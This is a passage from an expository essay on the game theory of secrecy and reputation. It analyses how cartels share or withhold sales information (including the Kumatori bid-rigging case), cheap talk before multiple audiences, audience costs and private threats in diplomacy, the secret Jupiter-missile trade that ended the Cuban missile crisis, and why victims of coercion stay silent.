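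In return, A gains 0.5 in every month when it would otherwise have charged the high price. If it would have done so more than 54% of the time, the permanent cut is profitable. So in any equilibrium without talk, each firm charges the high price at most 54% of the time, and the two firms earn on average no more than 5.4 each, out of a possible 10.

A's price cut is profitable whatever strategy B uses, so this argument avoids having to work out what each firm believes about the other, which is the hardest part of private monitoring. But it applies only to firms that are not very patient. At δ = 0.99, B's reaction could cost A up to 2.97 a month, so the argument no longer rules anything out. This is consistent with Sugaya's folk theorem, in which sufficiently patient players can cooperate without talking.

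### Reports that nobody can check

Now suppose the firms announce their monthly sales to each other simultaneously and cannot verify the figures. While both charge the high price, each has good sales in half of all months and poor sales in the rest, and their results match 99% of the time because the same swings in demand affect both. If A cuts its price, B has good sales in 48% of months instead of 50%, and its results become independent of A's.

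The firms keep the price high as long as their reports match, and they compete forever after the first mismatch. A loyal firm with poor sales is almost sure that its rival had poor sales too, so it does best to report the truth. If A cuts its price, it can no longer predict B's report from its own sales. Its best guess, that B had a poor month, is right only 52% of the time, so each month of cheating carries a 48% risk of a permanent price war. Loyalty is worth about 9.2 to A, compared with 5.8 if it cheats for one month and 2.8 if it cheats forever.

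Communication therefore raises each firm's expected payoff from at most 5.4 to 9.2, even though either firm could lie. In the 1998 theorems on communication, players told the truth because their reports did not affect their own payoffs. Here each firm has an incentive to tell the truth, because a false report would probably contradict its rival's. Awaya and Krishna extend this to any number of players by combining all the reports into a score, and a low score makes punishment more likely.

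The scheme works only if a price cut weakens the correlation between the firms' sales. Awaya and Krishna (2016) derived this effect from random differences in how hard it is for consumers to search for a better price. They show that talking doesn't help if a price cut strengthens the correlation instead. A discount for a single large customer might also be hard to catch, because the rest of the firm's sales would still rise and fall with its rival's. The Konstanz experiment suggested that people may not use such evidence well.

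Real cartels have relied on unverified reports. In the early 1990s, the producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, phoned or mailed their sales figures to a manager at one member, Ajinomoto, who compiled them into a spreadsheet for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less, which gave it a reason to under-report, and there are a few accounts of members doing so. The lysine cartel shows that firms find such figures useful, but it doesn't show that members reported honestly for the reason Awaya and Krishna give. In several other cartels, reliable sales data became available about a year later, so members may simply have feared that a lie would be discovered.

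### Cartels that kept data from their own members

Some cartels have tried to make every sale visible. American sugar refiners met weekly from the late 1920s through a trade body called the Sugar Institute. According to Genesove and Mullin's study of the institute, it did not fix prices directly but standardised the terms of sale so that a hidden discount would stand out. Other cartels deliberately shared less information. At Italian meetings of the cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales. Each member could then see the total and work out its own market share, but not anyone else's.

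Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, distinguish three effects of giving cartel members more information about one another. It makes cheating easier to detect and helps members set the most profitable prices for current demand, but it also shows a member when and where cheating would pay best. Wolitzky told MIT News (*Study offers new view of how cartels work*) that a firm tempted to enter a rival's market can do it better if it has information about that market.

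The third effect matters most when a cartel divides territories or customers. Suppose a northern and a southern firm have agreed to stay out of each other's markets. The southern firm fills one large order a month. It charges 10 if demand was strong the month before and 6 if it was weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely. The northern firm could fill the southern order at a cost of 2. It earns 8 a month at home, and if it enters the southern market, it loses this income from the next month on.

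If the northern firm knows nothing about southern demand, it can bid just under 6 and be sure of the order, or just under 10 and win it half the time. Either way it gains about 4 on average. It stays out if

4 ≤ (δ/(1−δ)) × 8,

which requires δ to be at least one third. If the southern firm shares figures that reveal its demand, the northern firm can wait for a strong month, bid just under 10 and gain 8. It then stays out only if δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.4, the two firms can divide the market only if they keep these figures from each other.

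Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version of this. Their theorem assumes that a firm always knows when someone has entered its home market, so extra information doesn't improve monitoring, and that knowing conditions in other markets wouldn't help a firm set its own price, so extra information doesn't improve coordination either. Firms must also know one another's costs, so that they can punish an intruder as harshly as possible, and a signal about one price must not directly reveal other prices or demand. Under these conditions, more precise information can increase the patience firms need to divide the markets and earn the highest possible joint profit, but never reduces it.

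Firms can agree to ignore information that harms them when all signals are public and every firm's strategy depends only on those signals. This is why better monitoring never hurts in models like Green and Porter's. But no agreement can stop a firm from privately using what it has learned about a rival's market to plan an invasion.

When the theorem's assumptions fail, moderate information may be best. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, better information reveals both intruders and foreign demand. With no information, a cartel notices an intruder only if the intruder wins sales. With full information, an intruder always knows what price will win. With partial information, an intruder may be caught before winning any sales, so sustaining the cartel takes less patience than at either extreme. Sugaya and Wolitzky also find that secrecy can help when demand and costs never change, but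 their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149.

The historical evidence is suggestive. Producers of copper plumbing tubes in Europe protected one another's home markets. They at first shared figures on each firm's deliveries by country, but from January 1998 they received only totals from a statistical bureau. Each country required its own certification label on the tubes, which made imports easy to spot. However, the European Commission's account of this labelling is firm only up to 1995, before the switch to totals. Three of four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided up territories or customers, compared with ten of twenty others, but the difference is not statistically significant.

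Cartels may also have favored totals because firms didn't want to show their rivals their books. Sugaya and Wolitzky accept that this is plausible, but note that their explanation also applies to cartels that could audit their members, as the vitamin and citric acid cartels did.

Awaya and Krishna, in *Information exchange in cartels*, explain that competition law allows firms to exchange aggregate figures, on the reasoning that collusion is difficult if nobody can identify the price-cutter. But a cartel that divides territories doesn't need sales figures to identify an intruder, and in Green and Porter's model the firms punish one another without knowing who cheated, or whether anyone did. Firms under investigation can also cite how little information they shared as a sign of innocence, as Wolitzky notes, but this defence is weak if sharing less helped them collude.

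### A secret bid in Kumatori

Secrecy also helped a group of building firms in the Japanese town of Kumatori, which took turns to win public contracts. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) reconstructs the group's methods from court records. In August 2006 the town invited five of the firms to bid for a public housing project more than 17 times as large as their usual contracts. The group had chosen Imakatsu Construction to win. Any of the other four could have won the contract by underbidding Imakatsu, and a contract this large might have been worth the punishment.

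The organisers therefore made it hard for the others to cheat. An employee of the firms' trade association collected the project plans straight after the town's briefing, so that only Imakatsu could estimate the costs. On the day of the auction, an organiser showed each of the other bidders a slip of paper with a bid of more than 700 million yen, but did not tell them what Imakatsu would bid. Imakatsu bid 630 million, and the next lowest bid was 705 million. The gap was about 11% of the town's maximum price, whereas in the group's other auctions it averaged less than 1% and never exceeded 4%. According to the court, the organisers set the losing bids so high to stop the other firms from guessing Imakatsu's bid.

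Kawai and colleagues show why a secret bid can be more profitable than a known one. Suppose a firm that is due to lose the current auction expects to gain 100 from its future turns to win, and will lose that gain if it cheats. It will undercut any winning bid that it knows would bring a profit of more than 100, so a known bid can earn at most 100. But the cartel can draw the winner's bid at random and keep it secret, so that the profit exceeds any level *b* above 100 with probability 100/*b*, up to some maximum. A firm that tries to undercut at a profit of 150 then wins only two times in three, so it gains 100 on average, which is no more than it would lose by cheating.

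The maximum depends on the winner's own temptation to cheat. If the winner draws a low bid, it could secretly bid just below the others instead. With δ = 0.9, its future turns are worth 90, so the highest profit in the draw can exceed the lowest by at most 90. Profits therefore range from 100 to 190 and average about 164, if the town's maximum price is high enough.

The court records give unusually direct evidence of why the organisers kept the bid secret, though only for one auction. According to the records, two men chose the figure the day before rather than drawing it at random, but the other bidders could predict it no better than a random one. The secrecy did not make it harder for the group to monitor its members, because no firm can secretly win a contract to build public housing.

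The firms in Kumatori and in the divided markets gained by hiding how much a member could earn by cheating, while cheating remained easy to see. The fifty partners in the opening example should also be careful about what they share. A record of whom the bargainer has coerced would help them protect one another. But if the record also showed which partners were short of cash or had no other supplier, and the bargainer could read it, the bargainer could use it to choose its next victim.

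Anything that makes a cartel more stable harms the customers who pay its higher prices. They benefit from secret discounts and from any monitoring failure that lets the discounts continue. In Kumatori, the mayor showed little interest in recovering the town's losses from the group's other auctions. Residents sued, and a court ordered the town to claim about 375 million yen from 23 firms.

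## Messages and threats heard by several audiences

A player can tell different partners different things, just as it can treat them differently. It might privately threaten one partner while assuring the others that it never makes threats. Such statements are cheap talk, so listeners should believe them only if the speaker has no reason to lie. Whether it has a reason can depend on who else is listening.

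### Honesty with one listener and with two

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two states is true and two receivers, Q and R, who do not. Each receiver chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. Neither receiver cares what the other does, but the sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from Q's action and what it gets from R's.

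| Receiver's action | State 1 is true | State 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Q acts as if in state 1 | v₁ | 0 |
| Q acts as if in state 2 | 0 | v₂ |
| R acts as if in state 1 | w₁ | 0 |
| R acts as if in state 2 | 0 | w₂ |

Suppose Q believes whatever the sender says. In state 1, the truth brings the sender v₁ and a lie brings 0. In state 2, the truth brings v₂ and a lie again brings 0. The sender is therefore honest with Q alone if

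v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0,

and honest with R alone if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0. In public the sender has to tell both the same thing, so the conditions are

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

A speaker who would lie to one listener in private may be honest when a second listener is present. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. For example, a supplier knows whether the price of steel is about to rise or fall. It gains 25 if its main customer prepares for the right change and loses 15 if a rival does. In private, the supplier would tell the customer the truth but lie to the rival, so the rival would ignore it. If both are listening, telling the truth earns it 25 − 15 = 10 and lying earns it 0, so it is honest and the rival learns the truth too.

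Now suppose the supplier gains only 10 when the customer prepares correctly. Telling the truth in public would bring the supplier 10 − 15 = −5, so it would rather lie, and neither listener can believe what it says. The customer could have learned the truth in private, but the supplier is not credible when the rival is also listening, an effect called subversion.

Two listeners can also make a sender honest when neither could do so alone. A firm always wants bond-rating agencies to think that its profits are high and its union to think that they are low, so neither believes what the firm tells it in private. Suppose a good rating is worth 20 to the firm when profits are high and 10 when they are low, while modest wage demands are worth 10 when profits are high and 20 when they are low. A public announcement can win the firm only one of the two, so it gets 20 by telling the truth and 10 by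 lying, whether profits are high or low.

If the sender would be honest with each receiver in private, it would also be honest with both in public, because it gains from being honest with each and so gains overall. This need not hold in richer settings. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) allows three types of sender and finds cases where private talk is informative but public talk is not. This can happen only if the sender tells the two audiences different things in private, since otherwise its gains from the same messages would also make them worth sending in public.

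### How people behaved in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students. The games included the two steel examples and the firm example, with the same differences in payoffs. The theory predicts that senders tell the truth 100% of the time when honesty benefits them, and 50% when listeners have no reason to believe them. The table shows how often the students told the truth.

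| Game | First listener alone | Second listener alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty pays with both | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% |
| Honesty pays with neither | 72% | 63% | 56% |

Senders responded to the second listener much as predicted, although they told the truth more often than predicted in the subversion game. Listeners followed the predictions less closely. Under one-sided discipline, subjects in the rival's position believed the public message only 17% of the time, although it was true 92% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these subjects considered only their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. This can't fully explain the result, because subjects with the same conflict believed the sender 56% of the time in private. In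 the subversion game, making the message public reduced trust much more than honesty. Subjects in the customer's position believed the sender 97% of the time in private and 22% in public. Such mistakes tended to become less common as subjects gained experience.

### When a sender prefers privacy

A sender may prefer to speak privately even when it would be honest in public. In the first steel example, the supplier earns 10 by telling everyone the truth. The supplier earns 25 − 7.5 = 17.5 on average if it tells only the customer and the rival guesses right half the time.

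A sender may also prefer to tell nobody. Suppose that, without any news, the agencies assume the firm's profits are high and the union assumes they are low. The firm then gets both a good rating and modest wage demands, which are together worth 30 whatever its profits, compared with 20 if it tells the truth in public. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If each would stay for an even chance of getting it, the boss can keep both by not saying who will get it. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a sender to avoid speaking in public, though it may be happy to make meaningless statements in private.

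Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, study messages that can be more or less precise. In a version of their example, an adviser knows the right level of spending, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Two departments each set their own budget, and the adviser wants both to spend the right amount. Department A also wants to spend that amount, but department B wants to spend 25 more. The adviser's loss is the sum of the two departments' squared errors.

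In private, the adviser treats each department as if it were the only one. It tells A the exact figure, but B's bias is just large enough that B can learn nothing from any message. In public, the adviser acts as if it faced one department with the average bias, 12.5, and can credibly say whether the figure is above or below 75. In general, Goltsman and Pavlov find that the sender prefers private messages when the average bias is large, and public ones when the average is small and the receivers' biases are far apart. With biases of −50 and 50, neither department would learn anything from private messages, but the adviser could announce the exact figure in public.

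The adviser can do better still by combining public and private messages. It first announces publicly whether the figure is above or below about 73, then privately tells A the figure only if it is above 73. The expected loss is about 1,458 with private messages alone, 1,354 with public messages alone and 1,295 with this combination.

The adviser's silence towards A makes the public announcement credible. The adviser is always tempted to say "low" to restrain B. If A were going to learn the exact figure anyway, a false "low" would not hurt the adviser, so B would ignore it. When "low" leaves A poorly informed, a false "low" also makes A spend the wrong amount, which hurts the adviser. But the arrangement looks fragile, because A and the adviser would both gain if they could talk after a truthful "low".

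Private messages are less useful to someone who needs votes. In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) study a chairperson who investigates a project and then tries to win enough votes for it. Once the chairperson decides to propose the project, they want every member's support and would privately tell each member whatever was most persuasive. Members therefore learn nothing from private messages except that the project has been proposed. Public messages do at least as well, and can do better when two members each share some interests with the chairperson but conflict with each other. The chairperson can then win one member's trust by publicly siding with them against the other.

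Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, finds that private messages can help a sender who needs to persuade only some listeners, because telling some the truth and lying to others can make the sender more credible. In the model of Du and colleagues, any vote might be decisive, so the chairperson has no votes to spare. They also note that private messages are better if the sender can commit in advance to a rule for what to report, as Chan and colleagues (2019) found.

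### A reputation with two audiences

Conduct can also send a message to audiences that want different things. Bar-Isaac and Deb suggest the example of a manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director. The manager completes two projects each period, and both projects matter to both directors. A project in one director's preferred style is worth 1 to that director and nothing to the other, while a compromise is worth, say, 0.8 to each. Each director pays the manager what they expect the two projects to be worth to them.

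The manager finds one of the two styles natural, but the directors do not know which. A compromise reduces the manager's payoff by 0.3, and the unnatural style reduces it by 0.6. With no reputation to protect, the manager would use the natural style for both projects and earn 2 on average.

If both directors see both projects and δ = 0.9, the manager can keep to compromises and earn 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6. If each director sees only one project, the manager can no longer keep to compromises, because a manager who finds finance natural could show the finance director a pure finance project, at no cost, without the marketing director seeing it. In equilibrium the manager gives each director the style that director likes. The directors foresee this and pay only 1 each, which leaves the manager with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

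With mixed audiences, it may be unclear which reputation is best. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) show in *What is a good reputation?* that a player's payoff may rise and then fall as its reputation keeps moving in one direction.

### Threats that bystanders can hear

Suppose the bargainer from the opening example threatens one partner, the target, while the other partners are bystanders. A resolved bargainer would carry out the threat and a bluffer would not. The target will concede only if it believes the bargainer is resolved. The concession is worth 20 to a resolved bargainer and 10 to a bluffer, who has less at stake. If the bargainer speaks to the target privately, both types would claim to be resolved, so the target learns nothing from the claim.

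If bystanders hear the threat and believe it, some of them leave, and the bargainer loses k. At k = 15, a resolved bargainer gains 5 by threatening in public and a bluffer would lose 5, so the target can believe a public threat. At k = 5, both would make the threat, so the target again learns nothing from it. At k = 25, neither would, and even a resolved bargainer reassures the bystanders. The target hears the same reassurance, so it has no reason to concede.

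Models of crises between states produce a similar pattern. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* considers a state that faces diplomatic opposition unless it convinces a supporter of its restraint. The risk of opposition discourages bluffing if opposition would raise the costs of war modestly, but can lead states to hide a real willingness to fight if it would raise them substantially. In *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (Wolford 2014), a state that faces a strong opponent bluffs less because it needs a coalition partner's support, but a resolute state can prove its resolve by going without that support.

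Farrell and Gibbons ask what a listener should infer from hearing something in private that the speaker could have said in public. They leave the question open because, with only two states, the choice of forum could reveal the whole message. In the threat example with k = 15, the target should suspect that a private threat is a bluff, because a resolved bargainer would gain by making it in public. With k = 25, the target can infer nothing from the threat being private, because a resolved bargainer would also avoid a public threat.

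A private channel can also make public statements less credible, but only if its recipient would believe the private message. In the first steel example, if the supplier can phone the customer after speaking in public and the customer would believe the call, the supplier can mislead the rival in public and then tell the customer the truth. A rival that knows this should stop believing the public statement. In the threat example, the target would ignore a private threat made only in words, so a private line need not undermine public threats. But if the bargainer could privately prove its resolve to the target, bystanders should give its public reassurances little weight.

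Private messages may also leak. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) model two groups whose members can pay to send a private reassurance before an encounter. Nobody sends the reassurance if it costs too much, and it persuades nobody if it costs so little that hostile groups send it too. At intermediate costs, it makes conflict between peaceable groups less likely to start but does not shorten conflict that has begun. If there is even a small chance of leaks, one leaked success can lead to permanent peace, and one leaked failure to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favour private channels unless the public can be relied on to forgive past conflict after a single visible success.

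### Announcements that bind the speaker

Publicity can also make a threat credible by binding the bargainer to carry it out, whereas in the cases so far it did so by revealing what kind of bargainer was speaking. Suppose that carrying out the threat after a refusal would leave the bargainer 12 worse off. If it made the threat in private, it would back down, and a target that knows this will refuse. But if it made the threat in public and would lose 20 in standing by backing down, it would rather carry the threat out. The target can then believe the threat even if it knows the bargainer's preferences exactly.

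Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* the idea that a bargainer may gain power over an adversary by giving up its freedom to retreat. *Commitment Tactics* reproduces two of Schelling's examples from 1960. Union leaders may stir up their members until the leaders could not accept a lower wage even if they wanted to, and governments may make public statements before a negotiation so that opinion at home will not permit concessions.

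A bargainer could also create such a penalty without publicity, by depositing money with someone the target trusts and agreeing to forfeit it if the bargainer backs down. The target has to know about the deposit, but the bargainer can keep it from bystanders to avoid alarming them. Bystanders therefore cannot assume that a private threat is empty.

The target must also believe that conceding will end the matter. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat. Bystanders who know the terms can help enforce that promise by ending their own dealings with the bargainer if it demands more. Keeping the threat secret avoids alarming them, but it leaves the target without witnesses to the promise.

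## Secret concessions and private threats between states

The bargainer in the opening example is harsh in private and mild when others are watching. Governments often do the opposite, taking a hard line in front of voters, allies and rivals but making concessions in private. This is also reputation segmentation, but governments are protecting a reputation for toughness.

### Why leaders threaten in public

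A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support at home, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis between two states as a war of attrition. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost rises as the public confrontation goes on.

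Suppose that war would leave a leader 12 units worse off than backing down with no audience cost, and that the audience cost grows by 2 units a week. For the first six weeks the leader would rather back down than fight, but after that the preference reverses. A leader who is bluffing should therefore back down early, while the audience cost is small, so each week that a leader holds out gives the adversary some evidence that the threat is not a bluff. But if both leaders hold out too long, both will prefer war to backing down, and they will fight.

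Fearon found that the leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Visible military strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both sides took it into account when deciding whether to start one.

Governments have long threatened one another in private, and some of those threats have worked. This is hard to explain if public exposure is what makes a threat believable, because a private threat should then be cheap talk.

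### How a private threat can succeed

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) pointed out that the target of a threat has a domestic audience too. A leader who gives in to a public threat may suffer for it at home, but if the threat is private, the leader can hide the reason for giving in.

A simplified version of Kurizaki's game has three moves. A challenger makes a public demand, makes a private demand, or does nothing. The target then gives way or resists. If the target resists, the challenger fights or backs down. After a public demand, the target's leader suffers a penalty *a* for giving way, and the challenger's leader suffers one for backing down. After a private demand, neither leader suffers a penalty.

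Let giving way be worth 0 to the target before any penalty. Keeping what the challenger wants is worth V, and war is worth −W. If the target believes that the challenger would fight with probability p, it expects (1−p)V − pW from resisting. It therefore gives way if

p ≥ (V + a)/(V + W).

With V = W = 10, the target gives way to a private threat (a = 0) if it thinks war is at least 50% likely. If the public penalty is 8, it gives way to a public threat only if it thinks war is at least 90% likely.

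A public threat can commit the challenger so firmly that p rises to 1. A private threat leaves p unchanged, because a bluffer would make the same threat. But if the target already thinks war is 60% likely, it gives way to either threat, and privacy saves its leader the penalty of 8. Kurizaki's main result is that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. If the penalty were 12, the target would resist a public threat even if certain of war, so a public threat would cause a war that a private one could avoid.

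Privacy doesn't help a challenger whom the target doubts. If the target puts the chance of war at only 40%, it ignores a private threat, and the challenger has to go public to be believed. The game therefore predicts private threats where the challenger is already fairly credible and the target's leader would suffer heavily for backing down in public.

Kurizaki's historical case is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, which a tribunal settled in 1903. President Theodore Roosevelt had privately warned British leaders that he would impose the border the United States claimed if the tribunal failed to agree. The British member then voted with the Americans against the two Canadians.

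### What a private message can cost

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, including matters unrelated to the dispute. Like the loss of bystanders in the previous section, this risk can deter a bluffer but not a resolved state, so even a private threat can be informative. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager also credits Sartori with the argument that states' need to protect their reputation as bargainers makes their threats more credible.

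Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, offers a different explanation of why secret promises can persuade. A leader who faces strong opposition at home takes a risk by secretly reassuring an enemy, because the enemy can reveal the promise. The enemy can take the leader's willingness to run this risk as a sign of good intentions. Yarhi-Milo applies the theory to Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and to the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo agreement of 1993. Both sets of talks ended in agreement, so they show how such a promise can persuade but not how often one fails.

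States also hide some of their support for allies. McManus and Yarhi-Milo, in *The logic of "Offstage" Signaling*, ask why a major power would support a weaker state in ways that few people notice, when a more visible signal should deter that state's enemies better. They answer that embracing a dictator, for example, may hurt an American president in domestic politics, so the president may prefer to give expensive help quietly. The ally sees this help, but an enemy it would have deterred may not.

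Concealment can also hinder the state that practices it. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) models a hostile state that keeps up a friendly public story and is less effective at pursuing its real aims because it has to do so in secret. A friendly public story is therefore some evidence of friendly aims, even though a hostile state could tell the same story.

### Whether audiences punish empty threats

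Most of the experimental evidence concerns public threats. Tomz (2007) described an imaginary invasion to 1,127 American adults. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to intervene and then done nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the empty threat.

*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) reports that Tomz found a larger penalty when the president backed down after fighting had begun, but no sign that a show of force beforehand increased it. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which leaders raise their own audience costs step by step before any fighting. Trager and Vavreck's own experiment suggests that the penalty can still be large, and that a president can lose more support by backing down than by fighting a war without winning it.

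Part of Tomz's 16 points may come from people who dislike military adventures and disapprove of a president for making the threat at all, rather than for breaking a promise. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated this "belligerence cost" from the cost of inconsistency and argued that earlier experiments had mixed the two. Respondents also judged an invented crisis without hearing the excuses that a real president would offer.

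Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that clearly committed them, and voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's words. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to view democratic threats in the way the theory requires. Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that audience costs mattered. Reiter (2025) argues that states deliberately avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war.

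Defenders of the theory reply that even if audience costs were large, historians would rarely find a leader who suffered for an empty threat, because leaders who expect severe punishment will not make one. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, therefore estimate the costs indirectly, by fitting a model of repeated crises to the record of when states escalated and when they backed down. They note that a state may accept a large audience cost today if it expects a lasting peace in return, which simple comparisons would not capture. The accuracy of their estimates depends on how well the model describes real crises.

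The reply explains why punished leaders are hard to find. It does not show that leaders commonly use audience costs to prove their resolve, because leaders who avoid clear commitments are not sending that signal.

Kurizaki's argument for privacy depends on audiences punishing leaders who give way. Experiments on empty threats do not test this directly. Snyder and Borghard's evidence mildly supports it, since they found that the public cares about national honour whether or not its leader has made an explicit threat.

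### The missiles in Turkey

The best-documented secret concession of the Cold War ended the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The only public concession he received in return was a vague American promise not to invade Cuba.

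The night before, Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, had met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He promised that the Jupiters would leave Turkey as well, within four or five months according to the National Security Archive (2023). Kennedy wanted to keep the promise secret because Turkey was a NATO ally, and other allies might conclude that Washington would trade away their defences under pressure. He also feared that it would hurt his standing at home.

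Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing by sending a private letter that set out the arrangement, but Robert Kennedy handed it back to Dobrynin. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes Dobrynin's report, in which Kennedy worried about "where and when such letters can surface" and said that publication could ruin his political career. The episode partly fits Yarhi-Milo's theory. The Kennedys had given Khrushchev a secret that could hurt them, so they had a reason to keep their word. But returning the letter made the secret less dangerous to them, since they could have denied an undocumented accusation.

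Only nine American officials knew of the deal at the time, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023). Vice President Lyndon Johnson, the CIA director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were not among them, although all three sat on the committee that advised Kennedy during the crisis. Years later, Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen gave a Washington Monthly writer a list of only six people who had known, which also omitted Johnson.

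Removing the missiles without revealing the reason took months. American officials told Turkey and Italy, which also had Jupiters, that the United States was replacing obsolete missiles with modern Polaris submarines. The Jupiters were in fact obsolete, which made the story easier to believe. Turkey's generals were reluctant, so Washington reversed a planned cut in military aid and raised the ceiling from $120 million to $150 million. It also promised early delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir. The State Department told its embassies not to help journalists photograph the dismantling, to avoid comparisons with Cuba. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963.

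### How long the secret lasted

Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and reported that almost everyone he spoke to believed there had been a deal, partly because the Americans had set a deadline of 1 April. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, both denied it when the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked. McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, also denied it to Congress.

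Kennedy falsely told three former presidents that he had rejected the trade. He also secretly edited a magazine article about the crisis that accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because Stevenson had proposed exchanging missiles. The article made famous the line that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviets had blinked. Kennedy thus kept his reputation for toughness partly by damaging the reputation of Stevenson, who had first urged the exchange.

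Before Robert Kennedy's account of the crisis was published in 1969, after his death, Sorensen removed the passages that described the trade as part of the deal. İsmet İnönü, who had led Turkey during the crisis, told its parliament in 1970 that his government had learned in 1963 of a bargain with Moscow. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* used documents declassified in the 1970s to conclude that President Kennedy had privately made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the missiles. Yet twenty years after the crisis, Commentary's *The Missiles of October* still stated that the administration had refused the exchange. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, admitted the deal in 1988, and Sorensen admitted his edits in 1989, more than 26 years after the meeting with Dobrynin.

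### What others learned from the public version

Secrecy protected Kennedy from the consequences of giving way, but Khrushchev retreated publicly. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022), he told the Czechoslovak leader that both sides had made concessions and that he had won, but he could not prove it in public. His colleagues removed him two years later, in part because the outcome had embarrassed them. Fidel Castro, whose government nobody had consulted, recalled feeling treated as a "game token". Criss, in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, finds that the crisis damaged Cuba's trust in Soviet commitments and also Turkey's trust in American ones, despite the cover story meant to protect the alliance.

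Officials in Washington were misled too. Those who studied the crisis for the Defense Department did not know about the main American concession, the removal of missiles from Turkey, so they credited the outcome to the combined use of American power.

Johnson became president in November 1963 without knowing about the trade. In History News Network's *What Did LBJ Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Max Holland argues that Johnson believed carefully measured force had made Khrushchev back down, and that this belief made him less willing to offer the concessions a settlement in Vietnam required. Holland admits that the truth might not have changed Johnson's decisions, since the public and much of Washington would still have believed the legend. Gelb (2012), in *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy*, blames the same legend for American reluctance to compromise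 with Iran and the Taliban decades later. This claim is harder to establish because, as Gelb concedes, Americans disliked compromising with enemies long before 1962.

The case for secrecy is that a public trade might have been too damaging for Kennedy to accept, when delay risked nuclear war. Nobody can be sure that secrecy was necessary, because Bernstein's documents do not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out. Even if the secret was worth keeping in October 1962, there was less reason to keep it once the missiles were gone, and the false lessons kept spreading. By then the officials who could have corrected them had denied the deal to Congress and to their allies, and could not tell the truth without admitting that they had lied.

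## Victims who stay silent and records that leave things out

Khrushchev did not publicise the missile trade, although news of it would have made his retreat look less like a defeat. Victims of coercion often keep quiet too. In the first section's formula, q is the share of other partners who learn of each act of coercion. If only the victim and the bargainer know what happened, q depends on whether the victim tells them.

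### Why a victim may not tell

Making a complaint and proving it costs the victim c. With probability ρ the bargainer retaliates and does harm h. The victim also reveals that it gave in, which may attract others who want concessions, at an expected loss of s. Finally, the bargainer may offer a payment m for silence. Against all this, the victim has its own benefit from telling, b, such as a chance of compensation or the satisfaction of warning others. It tells only if

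b ≥ c + ρh + s + m.

This condition leaves out the benefit to the other partners. Suppose a warning is worth 1 to each of the other 49 and telling is worth 1 to the victim. The victim loses 0.5 by making a complaint and another 0.5 by looking like an easy target, and faces a 20% chance of retaliation that would take away 5. The expected loss of 2 exceeds the gain of 1, so the victim stays silent even if the bargainer offers nothing, and the others miss a warning worth 49 in total. If there are several victims, each may also wait for another to speak first.

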